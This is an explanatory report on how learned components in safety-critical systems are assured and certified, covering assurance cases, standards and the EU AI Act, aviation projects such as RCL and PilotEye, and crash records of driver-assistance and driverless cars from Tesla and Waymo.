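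The main criticism of assurance cases is that they invite confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to read ambiguous evidence in its favour. The worthless safety case for the Nimrod aircraft is a serious example. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) accepts the criticism. It regards competent external reviewers as a good defence, but notes that they usually arrive late, when changing the design is expensive. It therefore recommends looking for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, throughout development and recording them in the case. A team can also write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe, and assess how strong that argument is.

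The reply is convincing only if somebody has a reason to find serious doubts. Gohar and colleagues warn that developers could game an audit. A team might list twenty easy doubts, answer them all, and look more thorough than a team that lists three hard ones. The researchers propose a standard card for each doubt, or "defeater", showing reviewers who raised it and how, how severe it is, why the team dismissed it or what it did about it, what risk remains, and what event should reopen the question. They derived 16 such criteria from 46 papers and tried the cards on two systems, but have not yet tested whether the cards help reviewers find more faults.

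AI can also generate many doubts quickly. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines 171 doubts that an AI system generated for two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One is that nobody has analysed the inner workings of the car's radar and machine learning system, so its failures may be hard to predict. That is true, but it applies to almost every learned component, so an engineer still has to turn it into a question that a test could settle, such as whether the radar loses motorcycles next to a crash barrier. Such tools may help a reviewer avoid overlooking a topic, but they don't replace someone who knows the system and wants to find its faults.

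Assessment of a safety-critical learned component is stronger when the assessor comes from outside the company, joins early, sees the raw test logs, and must either publish any doubts the developer has not answered or report them to the regulator. UL 4600 allows this arrangement but does not require it.

### Overarching properties applied to a learned system

Aviation has tried a related approach. A working group with NASA and the FAA developed the overarching properties as a flexible alternative to a fixed list of activities. The applicant has to argue that a system has three properties:

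- **Intent.** The written description of what the system should do is correct and complete.
- **Correctness.** The system matches that description in all foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity.** Any part of the system that the description does not call for has no unacceptable effect.

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, applied them to ADIMA, a system that identifies the device plugged into a port on an aircraft's computer. In the prototype, the devices were coloured LED lights. ADIMA passes a series of currents through the device and records the voltages, which form a curve that differs by colour. A small network identifies the colour from this curve. A second network compresses the curve and rebuilds it, and a badly rebuilt curve means the device is unfamiliar. ADIMA would need only DAL D in cabin lighting, but it would need DAL A in emergency lighting, partly because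 driving the wrong device could start a fire.

The colour network classified all the training and validation data correctly. These data came from 20 lights of each colour. When the team connected motors or left ports empty, the network still output a colour every time, usually with complete confidence. The second network caught those cases, but it missed a green light of a different make whose curve resembled a blue light's, and the colour network classified it as blue.

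Luettig and colleagues could support much of the argument, but several defeaters remained. They could not show that they had tested enough, listed every condition that affects the curve, or thought of every kind of unfamiliar device. For example, nobody had planned for the green light, which was of another make. Luettig and colleagues were also unsure whether they had found all the causes of unintended behaviour, which innocuity requires. If such doubts remain for a tiny network that reads one simple curve, a developer of an image network should expect many more.

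The project also shows why independent assessment matters. The second network misclassified 14% of new lights as aged and 16.5% of aged lights as new. The team judged both error rates acceptable, partly because an aged light still works. That may be right, but the team had built the system and made the judgement after seeing the figures. They acknowledge that their organisation could not provide the independence that the highest levels require.

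### Who approves, and what they judge

In most sectors, the existing safety regulator decides whether a system that uses machine learning is safe enough. In the United States, these regulators are the FAA for aircraft, NHTSA for cars, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices and OSHA for machinery at work. The National Academies committee notes that the FAA generally takes part early in development, whereas NHTSA more often comes in near the end. A regulator involved early can object to the data plan before anyone has collected the data, instead of mostly having to judge what the company has already built.

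Regulators can judge the process by which a company developed a product, or the finished product. DO-178C is mainly a process standard, but aviation also tests products directly, as in the rules for automatic landing in poor visibility that Luettig and colleagues describe. In one permitted method, the applicant flies at least 46 successful approaches. If the true success rate were only 95%, 46 successes in a row would happen about 9% of the time, so the flights show a success rate of at least about 95% with the 90% confidence that the rules require. This is far too weak to show that dangerous landings are rare enough, so the applicant must supply the remaining evidence through analysis.

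A company can follow a good process and still produce an unsafe network, since nobody knows which activities reliably lead to a safe one. Product tests measure real behaviour but cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. Approval of a learned component therefore needs evidence from both the development process and tests of the product, and an assurance case is a reasonable way to combine it. This is still hard for foundation models, and Zheng and colleagues list combining evidence from different components as an unsolved problem.

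### International standards and the EU AI Act

Most of the standards that regulators rely on predate machine learning, such as ISO 26262 for electronics in cars and ISO 14971 for medical risk management. The newer documents on AI are mostly advice or early specifications:

| Document | Date | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | January 2024 | AI and functional safety in all sectors | Technical report, with no requirements to meet |
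| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | AI in road vehicles | Publicly available specification, a preliminary form of standard |
| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | Safety of automated driving | Technical specification |
| UL 3115 | March 2026 | AI-based products | Outline of investigation, a pre-standard |

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. They are not enough for Class II, but a developer can identify the properties the system needs and find other ways to demonstrate them. No known method is adequate for Class III. A small network that replaces a known calculation might come close to Class I, while an image network would be in Class II at best. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, meant to turn TR 5469's advice into requirements. DIN Media, a German standards publisher, lists the UL 3115 outline. In road transport, *Developing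 Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats the two documents in its title as complementary, because older standards do not adequately cover highly automated driving.

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. In the version adopted in 2024, an AI safety component is "high-risk" if EU product law covers the product and requires an outside body to assess it. The provider must then manage risks throughout the system's life, govern the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and show suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must also monitor the system after sale.

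Under the 2024 text, these duties apply to product safety components from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers need to check which date applies. The duties do not directly bind makers of cars and aircraft, but the EU must take these duties into account when it writes rules for those sectors. The National Academies committee found it essential to harmonise general AI standards with each sector's safety standards, and it expected a coordinated revision of sector rules and technical standards to take a few years.

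### Updates and models that keep learning

Approval covers a particular version, and Luettig and colleagues note that an aircraft maker cannot update certified software without certifying it again. Machine learning developers normally expect to retrain their models often, so the FAA wants assurance methods to include proportionate ways of assessing a revision.

When reassessing an updated system, it is sensible for the developer to compare the old and new versions case by case. Suppose the old camera network missed 100 of 10,000 recorded encounters and the new one misses 80. The new version might have fixed 60 of the old misses and introduced 40 others. If 30 of the new misses involve gliders that the old version detected, the developer should probably reject the update, even though it misses fewer encounters overall. The developer can also run the new version silently beside the old one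 before switching over, which takes little extra work once the equipment for a silent trial is in place.

A model that learns in use changes too often for the developer to assure each version. The FAA expects that the developer would instead have to assure the learning process, or build checks into the environment where the model learns. It considers this a subject for research and suggests that such systems may need new rules, such as recurrent certification. A developer of a safety-critical application who wants to benefit from new data should therefore collect the data in service, retrain the model offline, and release a new frozen version.

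The FDA has a way to make that faster. Under a US law of December 2022, it can authorise planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to its guidance of December 2024, such a plan has three parts:

1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make.
2. **Modification protocol.** It sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and deploy each change, with pass marks fixed in advance.
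3. **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks.

If a change follows the plan, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. For the kidney network, a plan might allow retraining on images from new ultrasound machines, as long as each version still catches 90% of obstructed kidneys on every machine. Using the network on adults would fall outside the plan and need a new review. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn do not trigger another assessment if the provider defined and documented them at the first one.

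Advance approval of a plan for updates is only as reliable as the pass marks and test data used to check those updates. Reusing a test set for repeated updates makes its results less reliable, just as reusing it for repeated training attempts does, so a regulator that approves a plan in advance should ask where fresh test data will come from.

### Drift monitoring and incident reports

A frozen model's performance can get worse when the conditions around it change. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 studies and articles on how developers watch for this in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the right answer for the same input, as when surgeons begin to operate on milder cases. The most direct check is to compare the model's outputs with the right answers, but those answers often arrive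 late or never. Developers then use substitutes, such as changes in the inputs or in how often the model gives each answer.

It may take months to learn whether an infant needs surgery, but a simple substitute, counting the kidney network's flags, would have revealed the problem within days. The network flagged roughly four kidneys in ten in the laboratory and every kidney in the silent trial. However, the same count could miss concept drift completely. If surgeons changed their criteria for surgery, the images and flags would look the same, so the hospital still needs to follow up some patients and check their outcomes.

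Monitoring also needs somebody with the authority to act. For each measure, the operator should decide in advance at what level to investigate, at what level to return the system to supervised use, and who makes that decision at night or at a weekend.

When a system causes harm, the law usually requires a report. In the United States, makers of medical devices generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that their device may have caused. The EU's AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days for most serious incidents and 10 if somebody has died, although medical devices mainly follow their own reporting rules. Such reports help only if someone recognises that the learned component played a part. A pilot who never got a warning may report a near collision without mentioning the camera system. The developer should therefore keep recordings that show which version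 was running and its inputs and outputs, and compare them with incident reports from every source.

Each confirmed incident should also prompt a review of the assurance case. If the camera system misses a glider in service, someone has to identify the claim this contradicts and the evidence that seemed to support it. The 300 staged encounters may have involved only dark gliders. Retraining on white gliders would then fix that fault, but the developer would also need to check which other claims rely on evidence from aircraft that all look alike.

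## Aviation: advisory functions first

Aviation regulators have followed the advice to start with applications where failure does little harm. In the two best-documented projects to put a neural network in a civil cockpit, the network advises the pilot, about altitude in one and nearby aircraft in the other. By early December 2026, no certificate had been announced for either, although the application for the second was five years old.

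### Recommended Cruise Level

An airliner's most fuel-efficient altitude changes with the wind, the temperature and the weight of the remaining fuel. Recommended Cruise Level (RCL), a function from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, suggests an altitude to the crew. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computing, so Collins used a small neural network instead.

Saving fuel was a secondary purpose of RCL. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports a panel discussion at which Kyle Ford of Collins said that RCL offered no new capability and that "the goal was to test the certification path itself". RCL is DAL D because it only makes recommendations and the pilot decides. Collins and the FAA could therefore work out what evidence a network needs for certification without putting flights at much risk.

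Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, describe the procedure. Collins began by sending the FAA a white paper that covered three subjects:

- **Design and use.** The paper described the network's architecture, its purpose and its operating domain.
- **Data and training.** It explained how Collins had collected and prepared the data, and which tools and settings it had used in training.
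- **Results.** It gave test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The two sides then worked out an issue paper, which Ford says took more than a year. The approved paper records a method of compliance, meaning the evidence the FAA will accept that the network meets the airworthiness rules. It applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. The FAA did not relax its demands just because the network was one part of a larger program.

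Bezzecchi and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that RCL demonstrated learned algorithms can be certified under existing processes. An issue paper establishes how a company may show compliance, but it is not a finding that a product complies.

RCL also avoided most of the difficulties that make networks hard to assure, because it replaces a known calculation. In addition, DO-178C does not require structural coverage or traces from source code to detailed requirements at Level D. Both requirements begin at Level C.

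### PilotEye

PilotEye, the real counterpart of the camera system in the earlier examples, uses a camera on a light aircraft to look for traffic that may carry no transponder, such as gliders and drones, and alerts the pilot. Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes* reports that the US avionics maker Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft model. EASA is reviewing the system at the same time. Avidyne is responsible for the application and most of the hardware, and Daedalean for the neural networks and the software around them.

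The project aims for DAL C. Daedalean tests hundreds of scenarios that vary the weather, the surroundings and the positions of the two aircraft, instead of flying the 300,000 failure-free hours that would demonstrate the allowed failure rate. It uses real video, simulated video, and real video altered to create particular encounters.

Daedalean has been flying an aeroplane and a helicopter over deserts, mountains and other terrain in Europe and the United States to collect data. Bas Gouverneur, then its chief executive, said in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025) that the company checks each network on a separate dataset and then locks the network.

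The expected date of approval has passed. *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that in October 2024 the manager of EASA's AI programme said its framework made a first certification of an AI assistant possible in 2025. In August 2025 Gouverneur was still aiming for the end of that year. But certifying aviation software normally involves four audits, which cover the plans, the development, the verification and the final evidence. *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), reported in autumn 2025 that the project had passed two audits and that the third was due to begin that summer. The third matters most for a learned component because auditors examine the test evidence at that stage.

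In January 2026 the Dutch defence company Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. Gouverneur moved to a post overseeing military programmes. Destinus (2026) promised to continue the civil work but also said the purchase would speed up uses such as guidance for interceptors and cruise missiles. There has been no public sign since then that PilotEye has passed its remaining audits.

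### Has a regulator certified any learned component?

Destinus describes Daedalean's technology as "certified" in the standard company description at the end of its announcement, but names no certificate. Only months earlier, AOPA had reported that no safety-critical AI had been certified for civil aviation. In 2024, Luettig and colleagues wrote that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems.

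The most plausible exception is a system that warns pilots when they may run off the end of a runway. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* reported that EASA's first AI approvals might come within 12 months, first for runway-overrun alerting and then for traffic detection. In July 2026 EASA approved a runway-overrun alerting system for Embraer's E2 airliners. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) mentions "predictive algorithms", which could suggest machine learning.

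However, an algorithm can predict without having learned anything from data. *EASA Certifies Embraer's Runway Overrun Alert System for the E2 Jet Family* (de Vries, 2026) reports that Embraer describes the system as energy-based and says it calculates landing performance in real time. Engineers can write down such a calculation. An aircraft that touches down at 70 metres per second and slows by 2 metres per second every second needs 70² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1,225 metres to stop. A real system must also allow for wind, slope and a wet runway, but none of this requires a neural network, and neither report mentions one.

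Developers could still add a network to this kind of system later. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, Urban's tutorial at Airbus, uses networks that estimate braking distance as its example for formal verification. Like RCL, these networks would replace a known calculation.

The public record contains no certified learned component on a civil aircraft. A company could have had one approved without announcing it, for example as a Level D function in a flight computer.

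### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI systems into four levels by how much people still do. It describes these levels in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorting archived flight data |
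| 1: assistance | Helps a person to take in information or decide | Suggesting an altitude |
| 2: human-AI teaming | Decides or acts under a person's oversight | Rerouting the aircraft while the pilot watches |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention | Landing with nobody aboard |

These levels differ from design assurance levels, which depend on the harm a failure could cause. An assistant can be critical if the crew has no other way to check its output, while a fully automatic drone over an empty field may not be. EASA also warns that having a person "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role, with the training and the means to take over.

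EASA's guidance covered only Level 1 in 2021 and added Level 2 in 2024. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only learned components trained offline on labelled data, and none at DAL A or B. It set these limits because the industry has little operating experience with machine learning and no accepted way to assure it at those levels. A developer also cannot claim a lower DAL for a network merely because the network is part of a larger system.

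The rules EASA proposed in November 2025, which it presents as its response to the EU's AI Act, cover Levels 1 and 2. They set general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this framework to each field of aviation. In September 2026, AVweb still described that proposal as upcoming.

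Level 3 first appeared in a draft concept paper in June 2026. EASA (2026) says the draft covers operations in which the human user may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts. The comment period closed on 12 August. EASA calls the draft a "vector of exploration", so developers can use it to see what evidence the agency may want, but not yet to obtain approval.

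Most systems now being demonstrated are at the lower levels. EASA picked ten finalists from 50 entries for a contest at its September conference. Of the three that AVweb describes, one helps crews compare their options, one analyses safety reports, and one helps engineers with certification paperwork. The maker of the cockpit system stresses that the pilot still makes the decisions.

### Standards first or applications first

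According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European approach begins with standards and the American one with applications. EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and has worked on general objectives before approving products. Its main reason is that machine learning requires learning assurance, and no existing standard describes how an applicant can provide it. The AI Act adds a legal reason to write general rules.

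The FAA keeps its existing processes except where they are clearly inadequate, and settles the remaining questions project by project. On the panel Evans reports on, Wes Ryan, who certified new technology at the FAA for 20 years and now works at Northrop Grumman, said the alternative was "trying to regulate every possibility up front". The FAA also started later. According to *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pham, 2024), an advisory committee urged the agency in 2022 to begin work on AI assurance, and the agency started writing its roadmap in May 2023. Because it had no guidance of its own, the FAA could learn faster from a real project than from drafting guidance.

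Applicants in Europe can read in advance what EASA expects, but may wait years for the final rules. In the United States, an applicant can start at once but has to negotiate an agreement that covers only its own project. RCL shows that this approach can work for a simple function. But if every company needed a year or more of talks for each new use, the FAA would soon run out of staff to conduct them.

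The two approaches overlap in practice. EASA also deals with early applicants case by case, through special conditions and similar documents, and the FAA supports industry standards. Both agencies are reviewing PilotEye, and Gouverneur told AOPA that each watches the other's progress to stay aligned. Alignment matters commercially because a company that has to produce different evidence for each agency may decide that a learned component isn't worth the effort.

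A deeper disagreement concerns what the evidence should be about. The FAA worries that the planned industry standard concentrates on how developers build a network and too little on the network they install. In meetings with industry it has named six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and provide evidence. For a network that suggests altitudes, they might mean the following:

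| Characteristic | Question for the altitude network |
|---|---|
| Precision | How close are its suggestions to the right answers in the data? |
| Behaviour | What does it suggest inside its operating domain, and what outside? |
| Expected error | How far off will it typically be on a new flight? |
| Confidence | How strong is the statistical evidence for that estimate? |
| Sensitivity | How much does the suggestion change if the wind reading changes slightly? |
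| Data completeness | Do the data cover every permitted combination of weight, wind and temperature? |

These questions suit a network with a few numerical inputs. For an image network, nobody can fully answer the question about data completeness, so the argument has to rely more on evidence about the process, as in EASA's approach.

The Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade group, argues in its *Policy Statement on AI/ML for Aviation* that AI should not face higher safety requirements than conventional systems with the same risk. That is reasonable as a safety target, since a failure does the same harm whichever kind of software causes it. But regulators accept conventional Level A software because decades of service support the methods behind it. Excluding networks from Levels A and B reflects the lack of a comparable method for them, not a stricter target.

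### The joint standard is still a draft

ED-324/ARP6983 is supposed to unify the two routes, as DO-178C does for conventional software. The committee drafting it was formed in 2019 and includes companies, regulators and universities.

Publication of the standard has been delayed repeatedly. In mid-2025, EUROCAE listed it for the end of that year. By August 2025, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still listed it as under development. In late October 2026, EUROCAE listed it as a draft due on 31 December.

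The draft leaves out human factors and information security, which separate reports will cover. A document on use cases, meant to show developers how to apply the standard, is not due until mid-2027. Its absence will matter most to smaller companies with no staff on the committee.

EASA has worried that the standard would arrive too late to support its rules. It also wants the standard to cover both aircraft and air traffic management, and to reflect experience from a wide range of projects. That experience is still difficult to gather because so few projects have got far enough to provide it.

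The committee as a whole set the cap at DAL C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its members, who include the regulators, could not agree on initial guidance for Levels A and B.

### Does the sequence lead to Levels A and B?

The cautious order has taken longer than the people involved expected:

| Milestone | Expected date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's first certification of an AI assistant | 2025 | None announced |
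| PilotEye's certificate | End of 2025 | None announced |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | End of 2025, then June 2026 | Draft, due 31 December |
| EASA's proposal for each field of aviation | 2026 | Still to come in September |

It is hard to say how much of the delay comes from introducing advisory functions first. PilotEye was among the first projects of its kind, its developers had no finished standard to follow, and Daedalean changed owners during the project. Nobody has tried to certify a Level A network first, so there is no such project to compare PilotEye with.

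The work has produced methods that developers can use at Levels C and D. EASA's concept papers set objectives for data, training and verification, and the RCL agreement gives the FAA a precedent for a small network. In 2021, EASA and Daedalean had only just worked through the steps of learning assurance in their joint study. AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021) described that study as making it possible to certify the first AI assistants.

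Whether these methods extend to higher levels is disputed. Daedalean maintains that moving from DAL C to DAL A adds verification steps but does not change the implementation steps. That may well be true, but there is no agreement on what extra verification an image network would need. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA report on research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

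The most direct attempt to move up to a higher assurance level is a research study for the FAA by the engine maker GE Aerospace and a sister company. The researchers had earlier built a safety argument for a Level D function, using the overarching properties of intent, correctness and innocuity. They considered that function too easy a test because a failure would have had only minor effects and the operating conditions were fairly simple. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to a hypothetical Level A system. Cameras on the nose and both wings photograph the runway after touchdown, neural networks estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and the autopilot steers the aircraft straight.

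The structure of the argument carried over, with improvements, which gives some support to the idea that methods learned in low-stakes applications are useful later. Paul and colleagues gave no weight to whether verification evidence already existed when they chose this example from four candidates, so their study examines what a developer would have to show but hardly tests whether that is achievable. They conclude that the approach needs further work before it is robust and practical across different levels of criticality.

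Planned guidance mostly extends to new techniques and more automation. The second edition of the joint standard will cover more kinds of machine learning, such as reinforcement learning, and EASA's latest draft includes Level 3 automation. Neither gives developers an agreed method for DAL A, the most critical level. Many functions on an airliner with no pilot would need DAL A, because nobody aboard could catch a failure. For now, Level 3 is therefore realistic mainly where a crash would do limited harm.

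The most likely candidates for Levels A and B are small networks that replace a known calculation, like those for ACAS Xu or braking distance. In 2024, the FAA estimated that agreed methods for highly critical roles were three to five years away, which means between 2027 and 2029. That estimate could still prove right for these small networks, but it looks optimistic for networks that interpret images.

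An image network might contribute to a critical function sooner if conventional components limited the effects of its errors. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation told the same panel that Joby's automation uses machine learning for only three functions, which are navigation without satellites, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Durand wants hardware and software around each one to detect a fault, alert the pilot and switch to a safe mode. The developer would then have to prove to Level A standards that the surrounding hardware and software can detect when the network has missed an obstacle.

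## Road vehicles: supervised everywhere or driverless in a small area

Regulators have not yet certified a learned component for a civil aircraft, but cars that depend on such components already carry paying passengers without a driver. US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the states set most of the rules for driverless cars. Developers could therefore choose the order in which they introduced the technology. Of the two best-known companies, one began with supervised driving everywhere and the other with driverless cars in a small area.

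### Two ways to remove the driver

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an insurer-funded US road-safety institute, explains the industry's levels of automation. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a person must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. At Level 4, the car does all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions.

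Tesla began at Level 2. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives on most kinds of road while the owner watches. The argument for this route is that the owner can catch errors while the car collects training examples from a huge variety of roads. A system that has learned to drive everywhere should then need little extra work for each new city. After Tesla launched a robotaxi with no steering wheel in Texas, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said "There's no fundamental reason that we are limited to Austin", according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Expands Cybercab To Dallas In First Move Outside Austin* (2026).

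Waymo started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. In 2013 it let employees try a car that drove itself on motorways while they supervised, and cameras recorded some of them using their phones, putting on make-up or napping. Waymo then decided to build a car that needed no supervisor and to limit where it could go. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

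Waymo says its cars are "already making roads safer in the places where we currently operate". It assesses each software release against a safety case before using it without a human driver, then checks that assessment against the cars' crash record. It cites RAND's work on the harm caused by delay in response to people who would rather wait for a perfect system. When a car encounters an unusual situation, it can ask a remote worker for information.

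Tesla lowers the stakes by relying on a person to catch errors, while Waymo does so by narrowing the operating domain so that fewer errors happen.

### Starting where a crash does less harm

Some developers have first tried to make crashes less severe. Mining companies have run driverless haul trucks since 2008 on private roads where they can keep other people away. The early trucks mostly relied on satellite positioning and radar, so their long record is better evidence for narrow operating domains than for neural networks.

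Nuro built small delivery vehicles with no seats and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. Such a vehicle has no passengers to injure and little energy. Kinetic energy is ½mv², which gives these figures for three typical vehicles:

| Vehicle | Mass | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicle | 1 tonne | 25 mph | 0.06 megajoules |
| Car | 2 tonnes | 45 mph | 0.4 megajoules |
| Loaded lorry | 36 tonnes | 65 mph | 15 megajoules |

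Driverless lorries also carry no passengers, but a lorry on a motorway has about 240 times the kinetic energy of the delivery vehicle. Motorway driving is simpler because there are few pedestrians and no oncoming traffic, but a lorry that fails to detect a stationary car can kill everyone in the car.

Delivery by slow vehicles is much closer to one, but the business has been harder to build. In 2024 Nuro, which had developed delivery robots, turned to licensing its driving system for other companies' vehicles, including robotaxis.

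### Why people watch reliable automation badly

A driver who supervises a good system has nothing to do for hours and then has to do the right thing within a second or two. Each uneventful mile makes watching seem less necessary. The driver also has to realise when the car has failed to detect a hazard. The natural way to find out is to wait and see whether it brakes, but at 45 mph the car travels 20 metres during each second of waiting.

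Improving the system can therefore increase the danger. Suppose a car makes ten dangerous errors in 10,000 miles and its driver catches 95% of them, so an average of 0.5 get through. If an update reduces the errors to one but the driver relaxes and catches only 40%, an average of 0.6 get through.

Evidence from real roads supports the same conclusion, but only weakly. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* compares news reports of crashes from January 2015 to August 2025. Distraction made up 28.7% of the contributing factors for vehicles with low-level automation and 9.8% for other vehicles, while fatigue made up 18.5% and 12.1%. But reporters may be more likely to ask whether a driver was watching if the car had automation. Speeding also made up a larger share in the automated group, at 24.0% against 13.1%, which suggests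 that different kinds of people may buy these cars. An experiment that gave the same drivers both kinds of car would provide much stronger evidence.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Professional supervisors have the same difficulty. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an operator behind the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

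The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. At each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crossings.

The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay hard braking for one second, to avoid stopping for false alarms, and expected the operator to take over. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The operator had been looking at a phone on and off throughout the trip and looked up about a second before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or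 make it less severe.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and inadequate measures against complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The design relied on the operator to intervene when the system detected a hazard late, even on long, uneventful night drives, when a person is least likely to be ready.

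Waymo also tests with people behind the wheel, so its approach does not avoid this risk altogether. But those people are employees whom the company can train, monitor and replace after a few hours, which Tesla cannot do with its customers.

### What supervised miles can show

In November 2025, Tesla claimed that owners using FSD in North America drove around 5 million miles per major collision (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). This figure measures the system and the driver together. If drivers prevent nine out of ten major collisions, the system alone would have one about every 500,000 miles. To know whether the system is safe without a driver, Tesla has to work out which interventions prevented a collision, and outsiders do not have the data to check its answer.

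FSD's crash rate also depends on the mix of roads it drives on. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a blog post by a critic of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) argues that FSD has become less safe because crashes have been rising faster than miles. But Motorhead also calculates from Tesla's reports that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% in a year. City streets have more crashes per mile, so a shift towards them would produce some of that rise even if the software had not changed. FSD's average crash rate is also hard to compare with that of human drivers, who cover a different mix of roads.

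### Waymo's crash record

Waymo published the newest peer-reviewed comparison of its cars with human drivers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer such collisions with an injury than human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag opened (76% to 98%).

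Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026, using much the same method. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human crash rate.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
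| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo's own crash figures include every crash in which another vehicle or person made contact with its car, whoever was at fault.

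An independent study also found a large, though smaller, reduction. In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often, so cautious driving does not seem to have caused extra collisions from behind.

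The choice of human benchmark strongly affects the results in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different kinds of crash, but IIHS also used the average for the whole urban area, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy neighbourhoods. Waymo's method gives a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles.

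Another objection is that a car with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles now carry no passenger. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) looked at the more severe crashes of several driverless fleets. Someone was hurt in 28% of these crashes overall, but in 44% of those with a passenger in the car. The figure for human drivers was 66%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between the driverless fleets and human drivers. Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which an airbag opened fell by as much as injuries did.

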